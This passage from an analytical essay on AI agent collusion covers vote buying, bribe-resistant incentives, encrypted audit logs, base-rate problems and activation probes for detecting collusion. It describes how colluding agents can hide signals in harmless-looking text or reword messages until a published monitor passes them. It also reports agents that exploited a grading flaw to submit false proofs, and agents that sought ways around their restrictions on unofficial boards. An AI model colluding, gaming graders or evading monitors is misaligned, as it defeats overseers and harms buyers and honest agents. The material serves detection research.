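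A commenter on the proposal found a way to produce a receipt without the operator's help. If an agent's vote is the first message, no earlier message can have changed its key. The agent then switches to a key that nobody holds, so it cannot change its vote later. Once the buyer knows what these two messages contain, the next agent can do the same, and so on until someone posts a message that the buyer cannot read. After that, the buyer can still offer two later sellers half the price each, since one unread message can have cancelled at most one of their keys. The fix suggested in the reply was for voting software to change every user's key as soon as the vote opens, so that no seller could count on being first.

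Another commenter pointed out that a seller could let the buyer install a monitor on the seller's computer. The reply was that stopping purely online attacks would bring most of the benefit, and that a monitored voter could still vote from a different machine. That seems right for people but less reassuring for software agents, whose owners can easily move them to a machine the buyer chooses.

### Keys that nobody can copy

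Buterin's design also fails if trusted hardware holds the original key and allows only key changes the buyer knows about. *Liquefaction* (2024) calls this key encumbrance, meaning that a program controls the key and the owner never holds it directly. The owner can then rent out the right to vote while keeping the account's money, and the buyer knows the owner cannot secretly override the vote. Dark DAOs, the secret vote-buying pools described earlier, can rely on this.

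Ordinary proofs that someone can use a key cannot detect encumbrance, because they also succeed when the key sits inside a locked chip or when several parties each hold a piece of it and compute signatures jointly. Kelkar and colleagues therefore introduced proofs of complete knowledge, which show that one party has the key in readable form. Austgen and colleagues describe such a proof as showing that an eavesdropper has seen or could have seen the whole key. An owner who could have copied the key can always use it to override a buyer.

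The method described in *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) requires the prover to compute a hash function on a huge number of inputs. It assumes that locked chips and joint computations are too slow to handle more than a fraction of them, so the prover must process the rest in the open. Those inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the key. Honest users also struggle with so much computation, so earlier proposals included using outdated Bitcoin mining machines.

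D'Antona and colleagues reduce the number of hashes by making each one depend on the one before. An ordinary processor might compute a proof of a million hashes in a few seconds. If several parties hold pieces of the key and need a hundredth of a second to exchange messages for each hash, they would take almost three hours and miss a short deadline. This version could run on standard hardware. Trusted chips don't have the same communication delay, so the researchers also propose a variant that needs a lot of memory throughout. Its protection depends on these chips continuing to have limited memory, which may change.

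Requiring complete knowledge also rules out the honest use of locked keys described earlier, where the lock stops an agent's owner from replacing its program's moves. An owner who can prove complete knowledge of a key can still replace those moves. A designer therefore has to choose, for each key, between protecting the public commitment and preventing a secret one.

### Partners who cannot agree on a price

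Even with perfect evidence, colluders need to agree on how to divide the gain. In the procurement example, the second seller's cost of 70 set the honest price, and the ring gained 20 by raising the price to 90. If that cost had been 85, the ring would have gained only 5. A first seller that thinks both costs are equally likely expects the deal to bring in 12.5 on average, and will refuse if the second seller demands 15. The second seller can say that its cost is 70, but it would say the same if its cost were 85, so the deal fails even though it would have brought in 20.

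Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, built this kind of difficulty into mechanism design theory. They let agents communicate and collude but gave each of them private information, then worked out which contracts would survive. Economists had often assumed instead that groups could not enforce secret agreements or that a designer could prevent them without giving anything up. Collusion can still do harm when agents have private information. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies agents who share the cost of a public good and have correlated private information, and finds that the best contract gives up some efficiency that the designer could have had if the agents could not collude.

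A designer can also create private information on purpose. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, consider an inspector who may accept a bribe to destroy evidence against a factory. Suppose that:

- breaking the rules is worth 40 to the factory;
- the factory loses 100 if the inspector reports it;
- an inspector who hides the evidence has a 50 percent chance of losing their wage.

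An inspector paid 80 risks losing 40 on average by taking a bribe, so the factory would have to offer more than 40, and it would be better off obeying the rules. But paying every inspector 80 is expensive. The employer can instead pay 80 to a randomly chosen 40 percent of inspectors and nothing to the rest, without telling the factory who gets what.

| What the factory does | Its average gain if every inspector gets 80 | Its average gain if 40% get 80 and 60% get nothing |
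|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rules | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks them and offers a tiny bribe | −60 | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 |
| Breaks them and offers slightly more than 40 | just below 0 | just below 0 |
| Employer's average wage cost | 80 | 32 |

After paying the tiny bribe, the factory is left with slightly less than 0, so it gains nothing by breaking the rules. Using more than two wage levels lowers the average cost to about 18.7, according to Ortner and Chassang's formula. They compare the two-wage scheme to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

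Random wages can also make inspectors easier to bribe if they already differ in ways the factory cannot see. Suppose each inspector has a private cost of accepting a bribe, such as guilt, and the chance that this cost is below *x* is (*x*/100)². If every inspector expects to lose 20 in wages by accepting, a bribe of 50 tempts those whose private cost is below 30, or 9 percent. If random wages instead make the expected loss 0 for half the inspectors and 40 for the other half, the same bribe tempts 25 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, or 13 percent overall. Ortner and Chassang prove that fixed wages are best when the cumulative distribution of private costs is convex, as it is here, and random wages are best when it is concave.

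An employer usually doesn't know the shape, and counting reports of wrongdoing before and after a change does not help much. Reports may fall because factories behave better or because they bribe more inspectors. Ortner and Chassang show that an employer already using random wages can learn more by comparing reports from inspectors paid different wages.

A bigger problem for automated agents is that the scheme assumes inspectors cannot prove what they earn. An AI monitor with a signed reward contract could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it would lose nothing by taking a bribe, and a cheating agent would then bribe it cheaply. In the example, the cheater would gain almost 40 from 60 percent of monitors and nothing from the others, or about 24 on average, so cheating would be profitable again. The employer would have to set monitors' incentives in a form they cannot prove to anyone,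 as with a receipt-free ballot.

### Confessing first

Colluders also depend on each other's silence. *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016) notes that most countries punish the giver and the taker of a bribe equally, so neither wants to report it. Punishing one of them less gives that person a reason to report the bribe. Leniency programmes apply the same idea to cartels by waiving the fine for the first member to confess.

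Suppose two cartel members can each expect another 10 in profit if neither confesses. There is a 10 percent chance that the authorities catch them anyway and fine each of them 50. Silence is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5 to each. Without leniency, confessing costs 50, so nobody does it. With leniency, the outcomes are:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 5 | −50 |
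| Confess | 0 | −25 |

The −25 reflects an equal chance of being first or second when both confess. Each member still prefers silence, but only if it is at least 83 percent sure that the other will stay silent. A reward of more than 5 for the first to confess would make confession better whatever the other does. The reward must not be so high that agents form cartels just to report them.

The signatures that make a side contract enforceable also make its existence easy to prove to the authorities. Colluders can respond by adding a clause under which a member that confesses loses a deposit, but to enforce it they must find out who confessed. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a similar problem, in which a wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against likely informers. If the authorities investigate only after a report, the investigation exposes the informer. The authorities therefore need to make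 their reaction less revealing, for example by also investigating some cases that nobody has reported, which means reacting less precisely to what informers say.

Leniency also works only if someone knows there is something to confess. In *Sticky Collusion*, some pairs of AI code reviewers kept approving each other's unverified work without any explicit agreement, so they would have had no contract to hand over.

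### Promises that nobody will enforce

A legal system or trading platform could also refuse to enforce any commitment not entered in a public register. Land registers in many countries protect house buyers in a similar way, since an unregistered mortgage generally does not bind the buyer.

In the prisoner's dilemma with deposits, C secretly promised A 4 for defecting. Under a registration rule, A could not sue C for the money, and any escrow service that followed the rule would refuse to hold it. If C registered the promise, B would see it before paying its deposit. The register could also keep the terms confidential. A deposit of 3 is enough if outsiders have promised A less than 1 in total for defecting, and a zero-knowledge proof about all of A's entries could show this without revealing any of them. B would then know that no registered promise overrides the deposit.

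The rule would need to cover only promises that depend on what happens in the mechanism, since honest agents may make thousands of other agreements a day. It could also require the return of any penalty paid under an unregistered agreement. In the procurement ring where the winner is paid its own bid, only such a penalty keeps the second seller from cheating. If the second seller could reclaim the penalty in court, it would cheat, so the first seller would not rely on its promise.

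But a court can only give orders to people it can identify and reach. A smart contract on another blockchain or a program in trusted hardware pays out whether or not anyone has registered it. C may also keep its promise so that agents it wants to bribe again will trust it. Registration is therefore most useful where a platform controls what a side contract would need, such as the agents' accounts, their deposits and the information about what they did.

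### When publishing prices helps the sellers

A public record that lets outsiders check an auction also lets a bidding ring, or the smart contract that enforces its agreement, check whether the ring's members kept to that agreement.

In the early 1990s, for example, Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete had rigid public list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. The competition authority thought more openness would help buyers find bargains. In October 1993 it decided to collect the prices customers had actually paid at 18 production sites and publish them by firm, with a delay of about three months. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, studied what happened to two standard grades of concrete.

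From January to October 1994, the average price of these grades rose by 19 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. The change was clearest around the city of Aarhus. Between the authority's first published figures on 8 April and its next on 5 July, prices at four plants there jumped by 20 to 25 percent, and then roughly levelled off. The variation in the plants' prices around their average fell from up to 30 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

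Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations:

- Demand was recovering from a recession. Concrete production was almost 20 percent higher in 1994 than in 1993, but still lower than in 1991.
- The producers were probably not short of capacity. In 1987, when they made over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994, they used about 41 percent of their production capacity and 62 percent of their delivery capacity.
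- Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and the price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

They concluded that publication had most likely weakened competition by revealing the secret discounts. They also suggest why the industry's own association could not have done the same job. A firm that secretly undercuts its rivals has a reason to lie about its prices, as some members of the lysine cartel did about their sales. The firms would therefore have needed a costly way to check each other's reports, whereas the authority took its figures from actual invoices.

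The timing and the convergence fit this explanation well, but the evidence is narrow. The four Aarhus plants made up about 60 percent of the weight in the national averages, and two of them had the same owner. Prices rose much less in the other two regions. This may be because the sample covered only half the sites around Copenhagen, and because the plants in Northern Jutland were too far apart to compete much anyway. Albaek and colleagues had no comparison with places where the authority published nothing, and no prices from before January 1994. The authority had some earlier data but refused them access. They do cite two studies of American railways that found freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms. The Danish authority stopped publishing in December 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

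Delaying official figures for longer would give a cheat more time to profit before its partners find out, but the delay may have to be very long to stop collusion. Take the two firms from the earlier example, which each earn 10 per period by colluding, 4 by competing and 15 by secretly undercutting the other. They value next period's money at 90 percent of today's. Suppose official figures are the only way to detect a price cut, and the firms compete forever once one appears. If the figures are seven periods late, a cheat gains about 26 before detection and loses about 29 afterwards, so the firms can still collude. If they are eight periods late, the gain is about 28 and the loss about 26, so cheating is more profitable than colluding. A delay works better against agents that expect to leave the market soon or can return under a new name, since they have less to lose later.

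Publishing only average prices hides which seller cheated. If one of ten sellers cuts its price from 100 to 90, the average falls to 99, as it would if every seller had cut its price by 1. The cartel could then only punish all its members equally, which could not sustain any collusion in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model. With only two sellers, however, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. A cartel may be able to enforce its agreement even if it cannot observe any member's prices, sales or costs, as *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes.

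Outsiders also can't check individual decisions from averages. A buyer could avoid this by publishing only each outcome and a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the sealed bids.

| What the buyer publishes | What outsiders can check | What ring members can check about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid immediately | The winner and the price | Every bid |
| Every bid after a delay | The winner and the price, but late | Every bid, but late |
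| The average bid | Very little | Whether the average moved, but seldom who moved it |
| The outcome and a proof | That the buyer followed the rule | The outcome, and any bid whose owner opens it for them |

The last entry is a weakness of ordinary sealed bids. A seller can privately show its partner the bid and the random value used to seal it, and the partner can check both against the public seal. Colluders can thus use a commitment scheme to produce the kind of receipt that coercion-resistant voting is designed to prevent. The auction would need something like Buterin's replaceable keys, so that opening a bid for a partner would not prove that the bid counted.

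Even in a receipt-free auction, the result reveals cheating if the cheat has to win to profit. Suppose the first seller in the procurement ring bids 89 and loses. The third seller's cost is 90, so the first can be fairly sure that the second broke the agreement. By contrast, the result of an election with 10,000 votes does not reveal a single changed vote unless the election is almost tied.

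## Auditing private communication without reading all of it

An auditor who could read every message between the sellers might find their ring before it collapsed. But the auditor would also see every honest agent's drawings, diagnoses and price limits. To avoid this, some designs record messages in a form that few people can open, and others have the auditor examine only results.

### What to record and who can open it

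Suppose the buyer in the procurement auction uses a trading platform where the sellers' agents may message each other about legitimate matters such as subcontracting. The platform could publish every message immediately, so that anyone could look for a bidding ring. But the sellers would lose their trade secrets, and a public record can also help a cartel check on its members, as published prices for concrete apparently did in Denmark. A ring could also escape detection. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that agents can embed coordination in messages that look just like harmless ones, even to an observer who sees all communication.

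An encrypted log keeps messages private unless an auditor has cause to open them. It could work as follows:

1. An agent sends each message through a gateway, with one copy encrypted for the recipient and another for the auditor.
2. The gateway stores the auditor's copy and hashes it together with the time and the previous hash, so each hash depends on all earlier messages.
3. The gateway publishes the latest hash every minute.
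4. After a complaint or a suspicious result, the auditor checks the stored copies against the published hashes, obtains the key to one conversation and reads it.

If anyone deletes or changes a stored message after the gateway has published its hash, the later hashes no longer match. In a variant, the gateway hashes the messages in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. This also lets the auditor show a court one message without disclosing the rest. In a log of about a million messages, 20 other hashes are enough to prove that the message belongs to it.

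The hashes show that nobody changed the log, but they don't show that its contents are genuine. A sender could send the recipient "bid 90" and the auditor "please send the drawings". The gateway can prevent this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that both copies contain the same text. Colluders could still encrypt the text with their own key before sending it, so the auditor would see only random characters. If the platform treats unreadable messages as a breach, colluders have to hide their signals in readable text or talk elsewhere. Even an unopened log shows who contacted whom and when, so forty messages in the minute before an auction closes would be a reason to open it.

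The auditor could also open some logs at random. In the earlier ring, each member gained 10. If each has paid a deposit of 500 that it forfeits when the auditor finds the ring in an opened log, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the auditor opens more than 2 percent of logs. If the auditor recognises only half the rings whose logs it opens, it needs to open more than 4 percent. Random opening deters colluders who don't look suspicious, but it also exposes some honest agents who have done nothing suspicious.

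With trusted hardware, no person needs to read the messages at first. The auditor's key stays inside a chip that runs a known program. The program reads the messages and releases only a verdict, such as "pass" or "refer to a human".

A verdict still reveals some information. If a rival could choose the program's questions, it could ask whether the buyer's limit is above 50, then above 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and find any whole-number limit from 1 to 100 within seven questions. The platform therefore has to fix the questions in advance and restrict how often anyone can ask them.

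The program also has to recognise collusion, which is hard even with full access. The monitor in COLOSSEUM, for example, read every private message but would probably have flagged many honest pairs. Publishing the program lets colluders run their own copy and reword a message until it passes. Keeping it secret prevents this, but then agents' owners cannot check whether it leaks their secrets. A platform could publish the program in sealed form with a proof that it releases only one bit per conversation, although proving that the verdicts are fair would be much harder.

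An auditor can test outcomes without reading any messages. Suppose the second seller's bids average 70 in auctions without the first seller and 90 in auctions with it. If there are 25 auctions of each kind and individual bids have a standard deviation of 15, the difference of 20 is nearly five times its standard error of about 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the first seller may enter mainly when the parts are expensive to make, which would raise everyone's bids, so the auditor would have to compare auctions for similar parts before suspecting a ring. A ring that knows about the test can also inflate some of its bids in auctions where only one member takes part, at the risk of losing those contracts.

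| Design | What it records | Who can read it, and when | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | Every message on the channel | Everyone, immediately | Signals hidden in ordinary text, and talk elsewhere |
| Encrypted log with published hashes | Encrypted messages, with sender, recipient and time | Whoever holds the keys, after cause or random selection | Hidden signals, talk elsewhere, and agreements in logs that nobody opens |
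| Check in trusted hardware | A verdict on each conversation | The program reads the messages immediately, while people see only the verdict | Talk elsewhere, and anything the program misjudges |
| Test of outcomes | Bids, prices and winners | Whoever holds the results, after enough auctions | Rare or small-scale collusion, and collusion that imitates competition |

Only the last design can detect the effects of a conversation outside the platform. It also flags agents that have never communicated but have learned to avoid competing, so a positive result does not show that anyone made an agreement.

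### One collusive channel in a thousand

Most channels are probably honest, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 channel in 1,000 is collusive, and that a test catches 95 percent of collusive channels but also flags 5 percent of honest ones. Among 100,000 channels, the test flags 95 of the 100 collusive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 2 percent of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

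In general, if a share *b* of channels is collusive and the test flags a share *r* of the collusive ones and a share *f* of the honest ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

Catching every collusive channel would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, because honest channels produce nearly all the alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 49 percent.

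The test is still useful for deciding which logs to open. The auditor would examine 95 percent of the collusive channels by reading only 5 percent of the logs. But the auditor should not fine anyone on the basis of an alarm alone, and it would also be reading the messages of 4,995 honest owners.

The auditor can do better by testing each channel repeatedly before opening its log. An alarm is 19 times as likely on a collusive channel as on an honest one (95 percent against 5), so each alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by 19, and each pass divides them by 19. Suppose the auditor opens a log only when the channel has produced three more alarms than passes. If the results are independent, an honest channel has a (1/19)³ chance, or 1 in 6,859, of ever reaching that threshold. About 15 of the 99,900 honest channels would reach it. All 100 collusive channels would eventually reach it if they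 kept colluding, after between three and four tests on average. About 87 percent of the opened logs would therefore be collusive.

Rose and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The monitor multiplies the evidence from each period and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1/α. An honest group triggers an alarm with probability at most α, however long the monitoring continues. They have not yet tested it on agents.

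Repeating the test adds little when its errors are not independent. Two honest agents with an unusual job, for example, may trigger an alarm for the same innocent reason every time. A different kind of evidence, such as a complaint or an outcome test, is more useful. If 1 in 10 of the channels that people complain about is collusive, a single alarm on one of them is correct 68 percent of the time.

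Nobody knows how common collusive channels are, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. Testing more pairs of sellers also produces more false positives. One hundred sellers form 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would flag about 50 pairs in a market with no collusion.

### Reading the agents' internal states

If agents can hide signals in ordinary text, an auditor may learn more by examining what happens inside the models than by reading their messages. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that checks these numbers for a pattern.

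Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four agents that voted on 50 questions. In some runs, two members had received private instructions to steer the vote and had agreed on a plan beforehand. The researchers tried five ways to combine evidence from all four agents. One took the highest score, and another compared the average of the top two scores with that of the bottom two. They also applied the probes, without further training, to other tasks, such as code review and news writing, and to a card game in which one player secretly passes information to a partner through ordinary table talk.

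The researchers scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collusive run above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the card game, the best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A Claude model that read only the conversation caught 11 of the 20 collusive games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusive when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

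The probes were less reliable in the other kinds of work. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, the best method caught only 38 percent of collusive runs. If 1 channel in 1,000 were collusive, fewer than 4 percent of the channels it flagged would actually be collusive. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because the sets of honest runs were small. For example, a test that flagged none of the 20 honest card games could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14 percent.

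All these agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but could not exchange enough information to do so, as in Cahyono's experiment. At least one agent approved work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds, and mentioned coordination in only 2 of these. The best method scored 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. The researchers do not know whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly, so the weak result may partly reflect doubtful labels.

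Probes need labelled examples of collusion, which an auditor may not have for a new tactic. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, avoid this by translating each agent's activations into words it is inclined to use and looking for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. If agents *i* and *j* devote shares $z_i$ and $z_j$ of their translated activations to a concept, the pair's contrast for it is

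$$\sqrt{z_i z_j} - \text{average of the same quantity for pairings of } i \text{ or } j \text{ with an outsider},$$

or zero if this is negative. For example, if a concept takes up 9 percent of one agent's translated activations and 4 percent of the other's, they share 6 percent. If the average with outsiders is 1 percent, the contrast is 5 percent. The method averages these contrasts and flags the run if the highest-scoring pair stands out enough.

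In the committees, the method scored 0.92 on average over four models, compared with 0.99 for probes trained on labelled examples. Its score rose from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three, so observing agents for longer helped. But on tasks where the agents had different roles, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Two honest reviewers, for example, share concepts that a developer does not. In a group of four, the method also cannot tell the colluding pair from the other two agents, because it only shows how the group splits.

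Molinari and Bettineschi also report that 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their translated activations just before replying, compared with 33 of the same agents when instructed to be honest. They chose these words partly because the words were common among the colluders, so the difference would probably be smaller in a fresh sample. Even if it held, a sign that appears in a third of honest agents could not justify opening a log. They have stronger evidence that the translated concepts affect behaviour. When they swapped two concepts inside the agent receiving the secret information in the card game, it misread one type of hand as its opposite 57 percent of the time, up from 2 percent normally. Random swaps had no such effect.

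Both methods require access to the models' activations. Developers have this for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model, but a trading platform that receives only messages does not. Molinari and Bettineschi's method also requires all the agents to run on the same model, because activations from different models are not directly comparable. If two sellers use models from different companies, neither company can make the comparison. A company that serves both sellers could, but it would have to learn which of its customers deal with each other. Neither method would find an agreement that the agents' owners made by phone and then put into two simple bidding scripts.

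Agents may also respond to monitoring. Rose and colleagues cite a later study by Das and colleagues, in which probes could still rank colluders above honest agents when the agents knew they were being monitored. But the share of colluders scoring above a fixed threshold sometimes fell sharply, so an auditor would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

### A swarm that cheated and complained

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that taking away agents' legitimate channels only encourages them to build unmonitored ones. They gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures to prove and encouraged them to collaborate.

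The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 conjectures to work on. They could use a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed the grading program. Their instructions prohibited cheating, but only the grading program enforced this.

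In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program. Others saw its false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it, and within half an hour the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The agents reacted in different ways:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
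| Objected or warned others | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

The objectors used the same channels. One checked the library and told three others privately that the proofs were worthless. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, warned everyone on the bulletin board and reported it. Some organised a boycott. They also sent complaints to a feedback address that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until after the run.

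Paglieri and colleagues, quoted in The Indian Express, conclude that developers should offer agents "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". They also propose penalties that increase with repeated violations and a way for agents to help make the rules.

The case shows that agents may detect and report cheating without being told to if they can see each other's work. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the warnings achieved little, since the problems had run out before anyone in authority responded. The library also spread the exploit. The Next Web writes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. This is true of the first agent to cheat, which found the flaw alone, but probably not of most of the agents that copied it.

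The agents also had a reason to object. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. In a procurement ring, by contrast, both members gain, and the buyer, who loses, cannot see their messages.

The experiment does not test the claim that denying agents channels drives them elsewhere, because every agent had legitimate channels. Testing it would require a second swarm with the same problems, no official channels and some way to build its own. The OpenAI incidents are closer to such a test, since those agents turned to message boards that nobody had provided, one of them on an old wiki. But nobody knows whether they would have ignored the boards if they had an official channel. The agents on the wiki were looking for each other's answers and ways around their restrictions, and an official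 channel would presumably have prohibited sharing either.

A better argument for legitimate channels is that they draw honest agents away from unofficial ones, which makes collusion easier to detect even if no colluders move. Suppose a platform discovers 1,000 unofficial channels, of which 10 are collusive. If a test flags 95 percent of collusive channels and 5 percent of honest ones, 16 percent of its alarms are correct. If the platform then provides a convenient, confidential channel and 900 of the 990 honest groups move to it, 1 in 10 of the remaining unofficial channels is collusive, and 68 percent of alarms are correct. The official channel has to be private enough that honest agents want to use it, which favours encrypted logs over open messages.

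### Secrets, master keys and rivals

Honest owners also have good reasons to object to encrypted logs. An auditor could misuse what it reads, and even the record of who contacted whom may be valuable. If an agent for a large manufacturer suddenly exchanges hundreds of messages with a small supplier, a competitor may guess that the manufacturer plans to buy the supplier. The gateway can hide the participants behind pseudonyms that only an auditor can resolve, but this makes suspicious patterns harder to notice. The platform can also log only conversations held during an auction and delete the logs after the deadline for complaints.

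A more serious worry is that the auditor's key could unlock everyone's messages. An attacker who stole it could read every trade secret on the platform, and a government might demand it for other purposes. The usual response is to divide the key among several holders. The platform could require any three of five holders to cooperate before anyone can open a conversation. Each would use its part of the key to do part of the decryption, so the complete key would never exist in one place.

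If each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of a break-in during a year, the chance that at least three of the five have one is about 0.12 percent. But if all five use the same security software, a single flaw could expose them all. Three dishonest holders could also secretly open any conversation. Dividing the key therefore reduces the danger considerably but does not remove it, so it is still safest to keep as little as possible in the log.

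Rival owners may also have no auditor they both trust. Suppose A's owner trusts only an auditor in its own country and C's owner trusts only one in a different country. Dividing the key between the two auditors protects both owners, since neither auditor can open a conversation alone. But if A and C are colluding, either owner may press its auditor to refuse. To deal with this, a platform can require all participants to agree in advance to the rules for opening logs, and keep the deposit of anyone who obstructs an opening.

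Outside a platform, the owners could each keep a log and publish its hashes. If A's log contains forty messages to C and C's log contains none from A, an auditor who can examine both will see that C's is incomplete. If both owners leave the messages out, the auditor has nothing to compare. Separate logs therefore help most when the two sides later fall out or one of them confesses.

### What the law asks for

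Competition law already has to distinguish agreements from behaviour that only resembles them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff must prove there was one. Similar prices alone are not enough, because firms that watch the same market may arrive at them separately. Investigators can therefore start from outcomes such as prices, but they usually need further evidence of an agreement, such as messages, contracts or testimony.

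Evidence of collusion can come from sources other than secret conversations. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents to American landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage and six landlords broke the law by agreeing to share and use confidential data about their properties, and by agreeing to use software that they knew would align their prices. Because each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, the Department could allege a violation even if competing landlords never negotiated rents with one another. According to the complaint, however, they did discuss pricing strategies at meetings about the software.

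RealPage settled without a ruling on whether these allegations were correct, while the claims against the remaining landlords continued. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval on 18 May 2026, though its summary calls the approval preliminary. The settlement mainly controls what goes into the software:

- When recommending a rent, the software generally may not use confidential data from competing properties.
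- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not conduct new market surveys for its rent software or host discussions among landlords based on confidential data.
- An outside monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and the government may inspect documents and interview employees.

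A monitor can check many of these rules without reading the landlords' private messages. This approach suits AI agents that share a supplier, because it doesn't depend on recognising collusive language. It would not cover two agents that exchange the same data directly.

The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), filed on 18 June as a later settlement in the same case, treats property data as confidential if someone could reasonably use it, alone or combined with data from other properties, to determine current or future rents, supply or demand. An encrypted message can meet this definition as easily as a spreadsheet. An auditor's report that publishes averages from landlords' private logs might meet it too, so auditors also need to be careful about what they release.

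Firms may also have to keep messages they would rather delete. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it for an expected lawsuit, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. An agent that erases its encryption keys after every conversation could bring its owner under this rule. Published hashes would prove that the messages had existed, but not that the owner meant to withhold them. That would depend on why the owner chose to have the keys erased and whether it changed the setting once a lawsuit became likely.

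According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An annotated copy of *Article 12* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety laws.

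This duty may do little to expose secret agreements, because it concerns events in a single system and does not require a shared log of messages between two agents with different owners. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that only bids for machine parts would probably not count as high-risk. Any requirement to log its messages would then have to come from the platform's own rules.
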